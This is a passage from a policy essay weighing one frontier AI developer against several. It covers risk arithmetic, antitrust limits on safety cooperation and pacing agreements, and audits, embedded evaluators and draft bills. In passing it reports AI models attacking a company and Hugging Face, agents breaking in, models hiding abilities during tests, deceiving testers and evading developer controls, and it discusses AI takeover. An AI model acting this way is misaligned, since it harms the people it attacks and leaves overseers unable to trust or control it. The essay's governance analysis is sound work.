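Multiplying the chances assumes that the risks are independent, but developers may share an alignment method that fails on very capable systems. In the extreme case, the laggards fail together, and the more careful developers fail only when the laggards do. The chance of a catastrophe then falls from 40% to 20%, and the total risk with four developers falls from 42% to about 22%. Scher's argument is strongest when failures have separate causes, such as one company's careless engineering.

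The risk of abuse isn't independent of alignment either. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) concludes that some influential alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier. A developer with an unusually low risk of misalignment might therefore have an unusually high risk of abuse, which would weaken the case for letting it be the only developer in the lead.

The calculation also leaves out any defence that safe AI could provide. A careful developer's systems might detect and stop a laggard's misaligned AI. To make four developers as safe as one, such defences would have to prevent about four in five of the catastrophes that the laggards would otherwise cause. That is plausible for some kinds of hacking, but much less so for engineered pandemics.

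A developer also takes a risk more than once. *Against racing to AGI* points out that catastrophic risks can arise long after the first AGI, for example if the first system is safe enough but a more powerful successor is not. A careful developer that took a 2% risk with each of ten generations of AI would have about an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe. So even a single developer needs to limit how often it takes such risks.

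Abuse also becomes more likely the longer power stays concentrated. A 3% chance of abuse each year becomes a 14% chance over five years and a 46% chance over twenty. A temporary monopoly is therefore much easier to justify than a permanent one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* recommends that the first project to develop AGI operate under an explicitly interim, time-limited arrangement, with permanent arrangements to follow. But an end date helps only if somebody can enforce it, and by then the project may be more powerful than anyone who wants to close it.

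### Comparing the harms

Adding the two risks together treats a catastrophe and an abuse of power as equally bad. That may be reasonable if the abuse leads to a permanent dictatorship, but many abuses are less serious. A company might use its AI to manipulate an election, for example, and lose its licence when investigators find out three years later. Such an abuse does great damage, but people can recover from it, which they can't do after extinction.

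If we count only permanent harms, and only one abuse in five is permanent, the total risk falls from 17% to about 5% with a single careful developer, but only from 18.5% to 16.5% with four developers and safer laggards. The case against a single developer therefore depends heavily on the claim that its power could become permanent.

Extinction and a permanent dictatorship are harder to compare. Extinction kills everyone and ends any chance of a better future. People under a dictatorship would still be alive, and some might have good lives. But a dictatorship could also inflict enormous suffering, and advanced AI might let it last far longer than any in history. One of the note's authors replied to a reader that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction. That reader would prefer control by almost any group of people to an accidental and permanent loss of human control.

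Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking that it would be worse for a person to seize power than for an AI to do so. He argues that today's models are usually kind and honest because companies train them to be, whereas evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty. A person who would seize power is also likely to be worse than average, and might be vengeful or sadistic.

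Davidson also gives strong reasons to think an AI takeover would be worse. An AI that seized power would be one whose training had gone badly wrong, so the good behaviour of ordinary models is weak evidence of how it would behave. People also know much less about what such an AI would want than about what humans want. And companies increasingly train models to complete tasks, which rewards effectiveness more than kindness. The Anthropic model that knowingly attacked a real company is slight evidence for this last worry. In a LessWrong reply to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, someone who had been at the Center on Long-Term Risk recalled that several people had considered the question and concluded that a human takeover was probably better on average.

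Even if Davidson is right, a single developer isn't necessarily the greater danger. His comparison concerns a person or group that has already taken over the world, but most abuses of power would fall far short of that. An AI takeover might also kill everyone, depending on the AI's goals.

Expert surveys haven't settled how to weigh the two risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated the expected severity of racing between developers or states at 3.49 out of 5, and that of centralised power at 3.47. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at about 17% for racing and 18% for centralisation if organisations and governments carried on as usual. These estimates are too uncertain for the differences to show which risk is greater.

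When the experts assumed that organisations and governments would take practical, affordable precautions, their estimate of the risk from racing fell to 7%, while their estimate of the risk from the centralisation of power fell only to 11%. If the experts are right, racing is the easier problem to fix, which favours regulating several developers over replacing them with one.

But this is weak evidence. The survey left the precautions unspecified, so the experts may have imagined different ones. Its definition of power centralisation also included the unfair sharing of AI's benefits, which is a much broader problem than dictatorship. And it used a single category of "catastrophic" for anything from a million deaths or $100 billion in losses to the worldwide collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be equally bad, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian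 regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. So the survey can't show whether people should accept a higher risk of dictatorship in return for a lower risk of extinction.

### Beliefs that decide the question

The comparison depends most on how likely you think AI is to escape human control. In the illustration, if all the catastrophe risks were only a quarter as high, four developers would have a total risk of about 14%, slightly less than the single developer's 15%. Hadshar and Davidson's verdict therefore relies heavily on their low estimate of the risk from misalignment, as one reader pointed out. They reply that centralising might be a mistake even if the risk were much higher, because it could intensify the race with China. That is possible, but the argument then depends on a prediction about China that they consider very uncertain.

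People also disagree about how quickly AI will improve after it reaches human level. If it becomes vastly superhuman within weeks, the first system may determine the outcome, and a second developer three months behind would be no check on it. The first developer's care would then matter more than the number of competitors. If progress takes years, rivals have time to examine the leader's systems and governments to respond.

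Someone who thinks the US government could regulate AI well has less reason to want a single project, because regulation could make several developers safe enough. Someone who thinks the government would regulate badly might want a single project to avoid a race, but would also have good reason not to trust the government with one. *AI centralization and the one ring*, which deliberately presents only the case against centralisation, accepts that high safety standards may be harder to agree on with several developers.

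Part of the remaining disagreement is over what "centralisation" means. Scher thinks that rules strict enough to determine who may train which models, and when, amount to centralisation. Davidson uses the term only when a single project does all the pretraining, and thinks the best arrangements with several developers would involve rules of that kind. Both could therefore support having two or three developers that need outside permission before training a much more capable model. Whoever gave that permission would hold a great deal of power, but wouldn't necessarily have an AI of their own to abuse.

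## Safety cooperation between rivals and antitrust law

Having two or three developers is much safer if none of them feels forced to race. Rivals could ease that pressure by cooperating on safety while still competing for customers. They could share safety methods, test each other's models, or agree on how fast to develop AI. American antitrust law leaves them a lot of room to share methods and test models, but very little to agree on speed.

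### Methods, tests and pace

Developers that *share safety methods* tell each other how to find or fix a danger. Suppose Google works out how to catch a model that hides its abilities during tests. If Google publishes the method, a laggard that lacks only the skill becomes safer at almost no cost, though one that lacks the money or the will may still not use it. But companies have a reason to keep their best methods secret, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it easier to sell. They will most readily share what has little commercial value, such as descriptions of attacks.

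In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published the results. A rival has the skill and the motive to find faults, but it also has a motive to exaggerate them, so it helps if outsiders can repeat the tests. Developers can refuse to take part, although anyone can test a model whose weights are published. They also don't have to fix the faults that the tests find.

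A *pacing agreement* commits competitors to slowing down together, and it is the only one of these activities that directly removes the pressure to race. Suppose each of two companies assigns 4 points to racing while the other pauses, 3 to pausing together, 2 to racing together and 0 to pausing alone. Racing scores higher whatever the other company does, by 4 to 3 if it pauses and 2 to 0 if it races. So both race and get 2, though each would have got 3 if both had paused. A promise to pause changes this only if each company can check that the other has stopped.

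If the leading developers paused together, Chinese developers would have less to copy, as ChinaTalk argues, but a laggard that does its own research could use the time to catch up. The leaders would then want someone to hold that laggard back too, so a pacing agreement among careful developers can easily turn into a campaign to restrict everyone else.

Testing makes rivals a better check on the leader because they learn about its mistakes, but a pacing agreement weakens that check. Rivals have promised not to overtake the leader while the agreement lasts, even if the leader behaves badly, and they may hesitate to criticise a partner whose cooperation they need.

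### The dispute of 2026

By April the leading laboratories were already cooperating to protect their business. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese companies that were replicating their work. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, wouldn't discuss their collaboration. He said he was open to "creative solutions", but that his division still had to crack down on unlawful collaboration.

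In a statement signed in July, senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. In August, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discussed a proposed bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security.

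The argument became public on 12 September, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, partly in response to the summer's break-ins by AI agents. Anthropic could admit embedded evaluators without anyone's permission. But Amodei also wanted developers in democratic countries to coordinate. The law firm Holland & Knight says they might jointly limit things such as the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between laboratories "or at least enable" them. The government wouldn't have to take part in the talks, but it would have to grant a narrow antitrust waiver.

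Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI risks for several weeks. He compared this to airlines helping each other with safety.

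Amodei and Altman may have been talking about different things. Companies can share a lot of safety information without an antitrust waiver, but that doesn't mean they can agree on how fast to develop AI. Airlines, for example, share data about near misses, but this doesn't entitle them to decide together how many planes to fly.

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department. On the day Lehane spoke, Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The combination matters because regulation can make it expensive to enter a market, and an exemption can excuse the companies already there from competing with each other. An exemption by itself protects those companies much less, because if they slow down, they lose customers to any company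 that keeps going. Ferguson's objection is therefore weaker against a waiver that comes without restrictions on newcomers, though the companies that received one would soon have a reason to ask for such restrictions.

Two officials from the previous administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, argued that existing laws could already deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division, said AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to make their products safe, and that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. They have a good point about products that harm their own users, since the seller can hold such a product back. But this doesn't address the complaint in the July statement that a company holding back alone falls behind.

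The Justice Department was more open. On 17 September Stanley Woodward, who by then headed the antitrust division, said the administration was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover threats from AI. He promised to meet any frontier laboratory that wanted a meeting and said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Three weeks later, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators. Koenig describes the exemption they wanted as broad, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one.

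Earlier in 2026, senators had already secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, were behind the effort. The word "sought" in the headline suggests that the provision didn't survive negotiations over the bill. Companies were still asking for an exemption in October, so the provision hadn't settled the matter.

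On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly endorsing Amodei's proposals, mostly on 12 September, and that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable. Huamani reports that they don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Their lead lawyer thinks AI could kill everyone if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

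SpaceXAI tried to split off from the case and invoked arbitration, but the subscribers opposed both moves (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let the company split off (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

On 3 December the Justice Department published guidance on a different AI question, how prosecutors should assess the compliance programmes of businesses that build or use AI, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026).

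### Two agreements under the Sherman Act

Suppose four leading developers make two agreements. In the *sharing agreement*, each promises to tell the others about new attacks on its models, signs that a model is deceiving its testers, and any fixes it has found. In the *pacing agreement*, each promises that for the next six months it won't train a model using more than a certain amount of computing power.

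**Is there an agreement?** Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. It doesn't cover a company that acts alone, so Anthropic's six-week training delay was lawful if Anthropic decided on it independently. The two imagined agreements clearly meet the requirement. The subscribers will have to prove that the agreement they allege exists, and four executives' praise for the same essay doesn't necessarily mean their companies agreed to anything.

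Courts can also infer an agreement from how companies behave. One sign is a company doing something that would hurt it unless its rivals did the same, such as pausing development for a long time. The more a pause hurts a developer, the more it suggests that the developer is careful, but the more it also helps a lawyer trying to prove a conspiracy.

Exchanging information can add to the suspicion. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), a federal appeals court in July revived a case against Atlantic City casino hotels that had allegedly given current, non-public data on prices and occupancy to the same pricing software. In 2025, a different appeals court, whose decisions bind the California court hearing the AI case, upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels. The law is unsettled, but four developers that told each other their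 release dates and then all delayed would be taking an obvious risk.

The Supreme Court has long read Section 1 of the Sherman Act as banning only unreasonable restraints of trade. It treats some agreements as illegal *per se*, which means that a court condemns them without examining their effects. These include price-fixing and naked limits on output, meaning limits that don't serve some wider joint activity, such as developing a product together. If four oil companies promised each other to pump 10% less, they couldn't defend themselves by saying that they wanted to slow climate change.

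A court could easily put the pacing agreement in the same category. Holland & Knight thinks no safety justification, however compelling, is likely to save an agreement that a court considers a naked restraint. The firm contrasts promising to slow down collectively with promising to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. The sharing agreement is much closer to the second, because it doesn't limit what anyone builds or sells.

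The developers could cite one precedent. In 1984 the Supreme Court struck down a limit on televised college football games, but it declined to treat the limit as illegal per se because a sports league can't exist without some agreed rules. AI companies could argue that nobody can sell very advanced AI safely without agreed rules either.

**Does it do more good than harm?** Courts judge an agreement that isn't illegal per se under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants must then show that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefits. The sharing agreement should pass because it gives customers better products and does little harm as long as the companies don't also exchange prices, release dates or training plans.

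The pacing agreement would still be legally vulnerable, because safety doesn't automatically count as a benefit. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that competing on price would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978, saying that Congress had already chosen competition, so a court couldn't accept the argument that competition itself was the danger. The main argument for pacing AI is very similar to the society's. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of expert opinions, one contributor says that the engineers' case arguably prevents officials from weighing lost competition against other benefits at all.

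The developers could try to argue that pacing gives customers the trustworthy models they want. That argument might work for everyday faults, but it would be harder to make for dangers that customers never notice, and preventing those dangers is the main reason to pace.

Developers might have more success with *capability checkpoints*. Under such an agreement, a developer whose model reached a certain capability, such as breaking into computer networks unaided, would have to pass certain safety tests before going further. Each company could move as fast as it could pass the tests, so the agreement would be more like a building code than a quota.

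But competitors can also abuse safety codes. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential American safety code, and argued that plastic could give off toxic fumes in a fire. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and attend its annual meeting, and won the vote by 394 to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the leading maker of steel conduit was not immune from antitrust liability. Another of the Chamber's contributors warns that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Leading AI developers could do the same with a test that only companies their size could afford to run.

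Even if the agreement was illegal, the subscribers would have to show that it harmed them. Legal 500 reports that in a separate case about Google's default search deals, a federal judge dismissed consumers' claims because they had no evidence that better search options would have been available without the deals. The AI subscribers may likewise have to show that they would have had better models without the agreement.

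### Partial protection

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research by requiring courts to apply the rule of reason, so a joint project can't be illegal per se. Partners that notify the government within 90 days also face lower damages. Someone who wins an antitrust case normally receives three times their loss, but notification limits this to the loss itself, plus interest and legal costs. If the sharing agreement had cost 10 million subscribers $12 each, the companies would normally owe $360 million, or $120 million if they had notified the government, before interest and legal costs.

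The Act does little for pacing because its definition of a joint venture excludes most agreements that restrict a member's research outside the venture, and the pacing agreement is meant to restrict research.

A company can also ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, which says whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed agreement. These letters have often taken months, but during the pandemic in 2020 the department and the FTC promised answers within a week on public health projects, so they can respond faster when they choose to. One of the Chamber's contributors asks for "prompt (!)" responses on AI.

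Officials also have a model for broader guidance. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They meant information such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not output or strategic plans. Similar guidance for AI could cover nearly everything in the sharing agreement, including a description of how a model deceived its testers. It would be much harder to extend to the pacing agreement, which consists of promises about output and plans.

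In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that frontier companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. He is right about sharing and testing. But a review letter or policy statement only describes what the agencies intend to do. Mondaq notes that courts may find such guidance persuasive, but aggressive private litigants might still sue companies for cooperating on safety.

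### How carmakers' cooperation became collusion

A European case shows how engineers who meet for good reasons can end up in a cartel. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. Carmakers can remove most of these gases by injecting a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust, and using more of it can make a car cleaner. Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, met regularly to discuss this technology. They reached an understanding on the size of their AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills. Each could then be confident that the others wouldn't try to clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do it.

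In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. This was the first time the Commission punished companies for colluding on technical development without any agreement on prices or market shares.

The Commission did not object to some of the companies' other joint work, such as a standard filler neck for the tank and shared dosing software. The companies broke the law when they agreed on how clean a car should be. In 1969 the US Justice Department made a similar accusation against American carmakers, suing them for allegedly using an agreement to share smog-control patents to delay the devices. The carmakers settled.

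Supporters of pacing can answer that AI developers would be holding back dangerous technology, whereas the carmakers held back technology that protected the public. This difference is important, but the same meetings would also cover safety work, where the developers could easily repeat the carmakers' mistake. Suppose four companies agree to spend six weeks testing the alignment of every new model. One of them had planned to spend ten, so that customers would trust its model more than the others. Once it knows that its rivals will stop at six, it has much less reason to continue. A safety agreement should therefore set a minimum, and members shouldn't tell each other how far they plan to exceed it.

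Customers couldn't tell that the carmakers had colluded on how clean their cars would be, and the European Commission learned of it only because a cartel member confessed. It would be even harder for outsiders to tell whether AI companies had agreed to do too little alignment work. AI developers that sell in Europe also have to obey European competition law, and an American waiver wouldn't protect them from it.

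### Exemption, guidance or convened talks

The table compares four ways to permit more cooperation.

| Remedy | Allows sharing | Allows pacing | Stops private lawsuits | Who stays outside the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow exemption for safety information | Yes | No | Yes | Potentially everyone except the companies |
| Broad exemption that covers pace | Yes | Yes | Yes | Potentially everyone except the companies |
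| Agency guidance or review letter | Mostly | Unlikely | No | Most outsiders, though officials see the plan for a review letter |
| Talks that a government convenes under a statute | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the statute's limits | Foreign developers, and anyone the statute doesn't admit |

Congress wrote a narrow antitrust exemption for cybersecurity in 2015. It let companies exchange information about cyber threats and defences, but not fix prices or discuss future competitive planning. A similar exemption for AI would reassure lawyers who worry about the sharing agreement, but it couldn't cover the pacing agreement without permitting the kind of planning that the 2015 law ruled out.

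A broad exemption would allow pacing. But if the government took no part, and Amodei said it needn't, a few companies would decide how fast AI develops, with nobody representing customers, smaller developers or the public. PYMNTS reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have asked whether even a limited waiver would strengthen the largest players. According to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily compared the proposal to a "club" that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Chinese state media have their own reasons to oppose a plan intended partly to keep China behind, but many of the trailing developers that worry supporters of pacing are in China, and they would have had no part in drafting the rules.

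Most of the Chamber's contributors oppose a formal exemption but see value in guidance. Officials can write guidance quickly and correct it if it turns out badly, but they can also withdraw it, which makes it a poor basis for a costly commitment. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The antitrust division's leadership has also been unstable. Its head left in February 2026, Assefi was in charge in April, and Woodward was in charge in September, by which time President Trump had nominated someone else. Guidance does have an advantage over an exemption because it would not change how the law treats outsiders, so a smaller developer could still sue if the leaders used a safety standard to exclude it.

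*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and suggests how to structure AI safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Aviation provides a useful model for such talks. When an American airport is severely congested, the government can invite airlines to discuss cutting flights, which would normally be a plain restriction of output. The law requires an official to chair the meeting, and any scheduled airline may attend. Airlines must make their offers to the official, not to competitors, and the government must publish a transcript within three working days. After such a meeting in August 2004, Chicago's O'Hare airport limited scheduled arrivals to 88 an hour for most of the day.

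AI developers could negotiate pace in a similar way. Each would tell an official how long it was willing to delay a training run, and the official would propose a common limit. Any developer could attend, along with independent safety researchers and representatives of the public. The public transcript could record who had promised what, though it might have to omit technical details that would help laggards build more capable models. Readers could then see whether the companies had discussed six months of extra safety work or how to keep a start-up out of the market.

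The airline law doesn't cover AI, so Congress would probably have to pass a new one. Alternatively, the government could use the Defense Production Act, which lets it sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence. Companies that follow such an agreement get a defence against antitrust claims. Officials must chair the meetings at which companies develop the agreement and keep a full transcript, though they can close a meeting that involves secrets. Using the Act could be quicker than passing a new law, but it would give a lot of influence to an administration that has already fought Anthropic over military uses of its models. It would be safer if the meetings included some people whom neither the president nor the companies could dismiss.

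Guidance is probably enough for sharing and testing, provided that any developer can join and the useful methods also reach developers that are behind. A pacing agreement needs a statute, because without one its members risk lawsuits and can't rely on a court to enforce their promises. Unless an official outside the leading companies can reject or end the agreement, companies with a waiver would be accountable mainly to one another.

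None of these remedies makes a lagging developer slow down if it doesn't want to. At O'Hare, the airlines knew that the government could impose limits if the meeting failed. AI developers would face no such threat in their talks unless the government could also restrict a company that refused to attend.

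## Public oversight of the leading developers

Public oversight could push AI developers to cooperate, as the threat of restrictions pushed the airlines at O'Hare, because a regulator can restrict a company without its agreement. It could also let a careful developer keep its lead while answering to somebody outside the company. For that to work, the overseer has to see what the developer is doing and be able to stop it, and nobody should be able to use those powers for private or political ends.

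### Reports, audits and evaluators

In a *risk assessment*, a developer sets out what its model could do, what might go wrong, and why it considers the remaining danger acceptable. Anthropic (2026) proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework* that large developers publish one at least every six months. By November, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei wanted to go further and require an assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as before release. The earlier assessments matter because a model can do harm before any customer has it. For example, the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was one OpenAI used only internally.

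A company that assesses itself has a conflict of interest. Mowshowitz values the reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, partly because they often embarrass the company, but he doubts that a law could specify a report that an unwilling developer couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to satisfy California's law and kept its own scaling policy alongside it.

An outside *audit* can check whether a company followed its safety plan or whether the plan is adequate. If the plan calls for one day of testing before each release, a compliance audit checks whether the company tested for a day, and an adequacy audit checks whether a day is enough. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require large developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit. The very largest would also have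 to retain independent verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department, according to Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*. These verifiers would judge whether the company's plan, followed as written, keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low, including when the company uses the model internally.

Auditors have a reason to please a company that chooses and pays them. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat once hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit whatever the true level. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed the system for about half of a group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their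 pollution. An evaluator chosen and paid by an AI developer has the same incentive to please, although what a model might do is much harder to measure than smoke. Anthropic's framework suggests similar remedies, including pooled funding and, in high-stakes cases, the random assignment of highly rated evaluators.

*Embedded evaluators* would work inside the company. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei describes a permanent team with nearly the same access as an employee, which would check both the training process and the finished model, and report incidents. He compares this to bank supervision, in which government examiners work on the premises of the largest banks. In June, OpenAI's staff looked into an alert about the agents' message board and let the evaluation continue. An embedded team might have made a difference, because it would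 have had no deadline to meet.

Bank supervision also shows that finding a problem does little good without follow-up. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's supervisors had 31 open findings against it. Evaluators who spend years among a company's staff may also come to share the company's views or hope for a job there. Anthropic's framework mentions cooling-off periods before an evaluator can join a developer, which would help more with the hope for a job than with the shared views.

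### Blocking and waiting

Somebody therefore needs the power to act on what evaluators find. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of an AI model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can with aircraft. An aircraft that fails its tests can't carry passengers, and the FAA can ground one that later turns out to be dangerous. But a release can't be reversed once the model's weights are on thousands of computers, so for open-weight models the decision has to come before release. The FAA is also an awkward example because it had delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

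In November Amodei extended the idea to training and internal use. This is a large change because a regulator that can block only releases has no power over a company that keeps its best model to itself. Critics of a protected lead fear that kind of company most.

His other new proposal is a waiting period. A developer that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier model, and the agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt.

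Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research, but the company must wait 90 days before using it. In that time, the company does as much work with its old model as it could have done in 45 days with the new one, so the rule delays it by 45 days. If the next model would otherwise have taken a year, that is a delay of 12%. If AI has accelerated research so much that the next model would have taken 60 days, the delay is 75%. A fixed wait therefore has little effect on slow development and a much larger effect on rapid development, which makes it a sensible tool against recursive self-improvement.

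Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI still thinks the periods are too short. He told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. He is right that the rule only postpones each acceleration. The exemption is another weak point. Tech Trenches complains that under Anthropic's own 14-day rule, the company itself decides which research counts as safety work. An interpretability tool, for example, might show both why a model deceives its testers and how to make the next one smarter. An embedded evaluator could at least see how the company classified such a project.

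### Amodei's principles and Anthropic's bill

Amodei's outline for legislation has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and pacing the frontier. Under the pacing principle, regulators could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold until its safety had improved to match. He prefers this to a cap on computing power but proposes no thresholds. The law would cover only frontier companies, and states could go further in most areas. Companies would also remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they followed the regulations, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains.

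Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models case by case. According to Common Dreams (2026), they argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine how dangerous a model could become, so companies might carry on as before with official approval. This is a serious problem, especially for the fifth principle, because a threshold is useful only if somebody can tell when a model has crossed it.

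Six weeks before the essay, Politico had revealed that Anthropic was showing members of Congress its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the draft turns the June framework into bill text. The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

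The bill would give the government only a narrow power to block models. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent, and threatened to kill or badly hurt over 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other department or official could suspend it. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the laboratories have disclosed caused damage on that scale, so Commerce would have to rely on a forecast to make its case.

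| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill | Amodei's November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Verifiers that Commerce licenses | Evaluators that register with Commerce | Agencies or licensed third parties, plus embedded evaluators |
| Grounds for a block | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or seriously hurt, from three causes | Unacceptable risk, or capability that has outrun safety |
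| Who can order it | The government, with limited court review of provisional orders | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | A regulator, under defined procedures |
| State laws | Overrides some | Overrides some | Leaves most in place |

Many safety advocates disliked the draft, and Mowshowitz collects their reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin objected that Commerce would have to show in detail why no milder measure would work, and that the bill required the court to consider the harm a block would do to the developer but named no considerations on the other side. He thought the bill would leave the public less protected than existing law does, because it would also stop states from suspending dangerous models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER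 Act in some important ways. He was surprised that evaluators wouldn't need a licence, because unlicensed evaluators are likely to compete to offer the least bothersome audit.

Amodei's November essay answers several of these complaints. Bullock called it very good but thought Anthropic should be judged by its actions. He said the company had so far used its influence to support only one federal bill, which did none of what the essay describes. He predicted that it would keep opposing strong legislation, but said it could easily prove him wrong by backing a bill that followed the essay. Until it does, the draft is better evidence than the essay of what the company is prepared to accept.

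Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wants a government agency to review the most advanced models itself. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted another bill on catastrophic risks.

### The rules already in place

None of these federal proposals has become law, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam notes in a survey of American rules. The strongest powers in force are European. Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to carry systemic risk, and its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, running its own evaluations and, if necessary, ordering a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European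 market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

These powers apply mainly to models that companies put on the European market. A developer that used its best model only inside its Californian offices would largely escape them. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. So the Commission has the least power over companies' internal use and military use, the two areas most relevant to a seizure of power.

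US state laws require developers to disclose information more than they restrict what developers do. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will add annual independent compliance audits from 2028, but a company could pass these every year by faithfully following an inadequate published plan. Connecticut concentrates on internal reporting channels and whistleblower protection.

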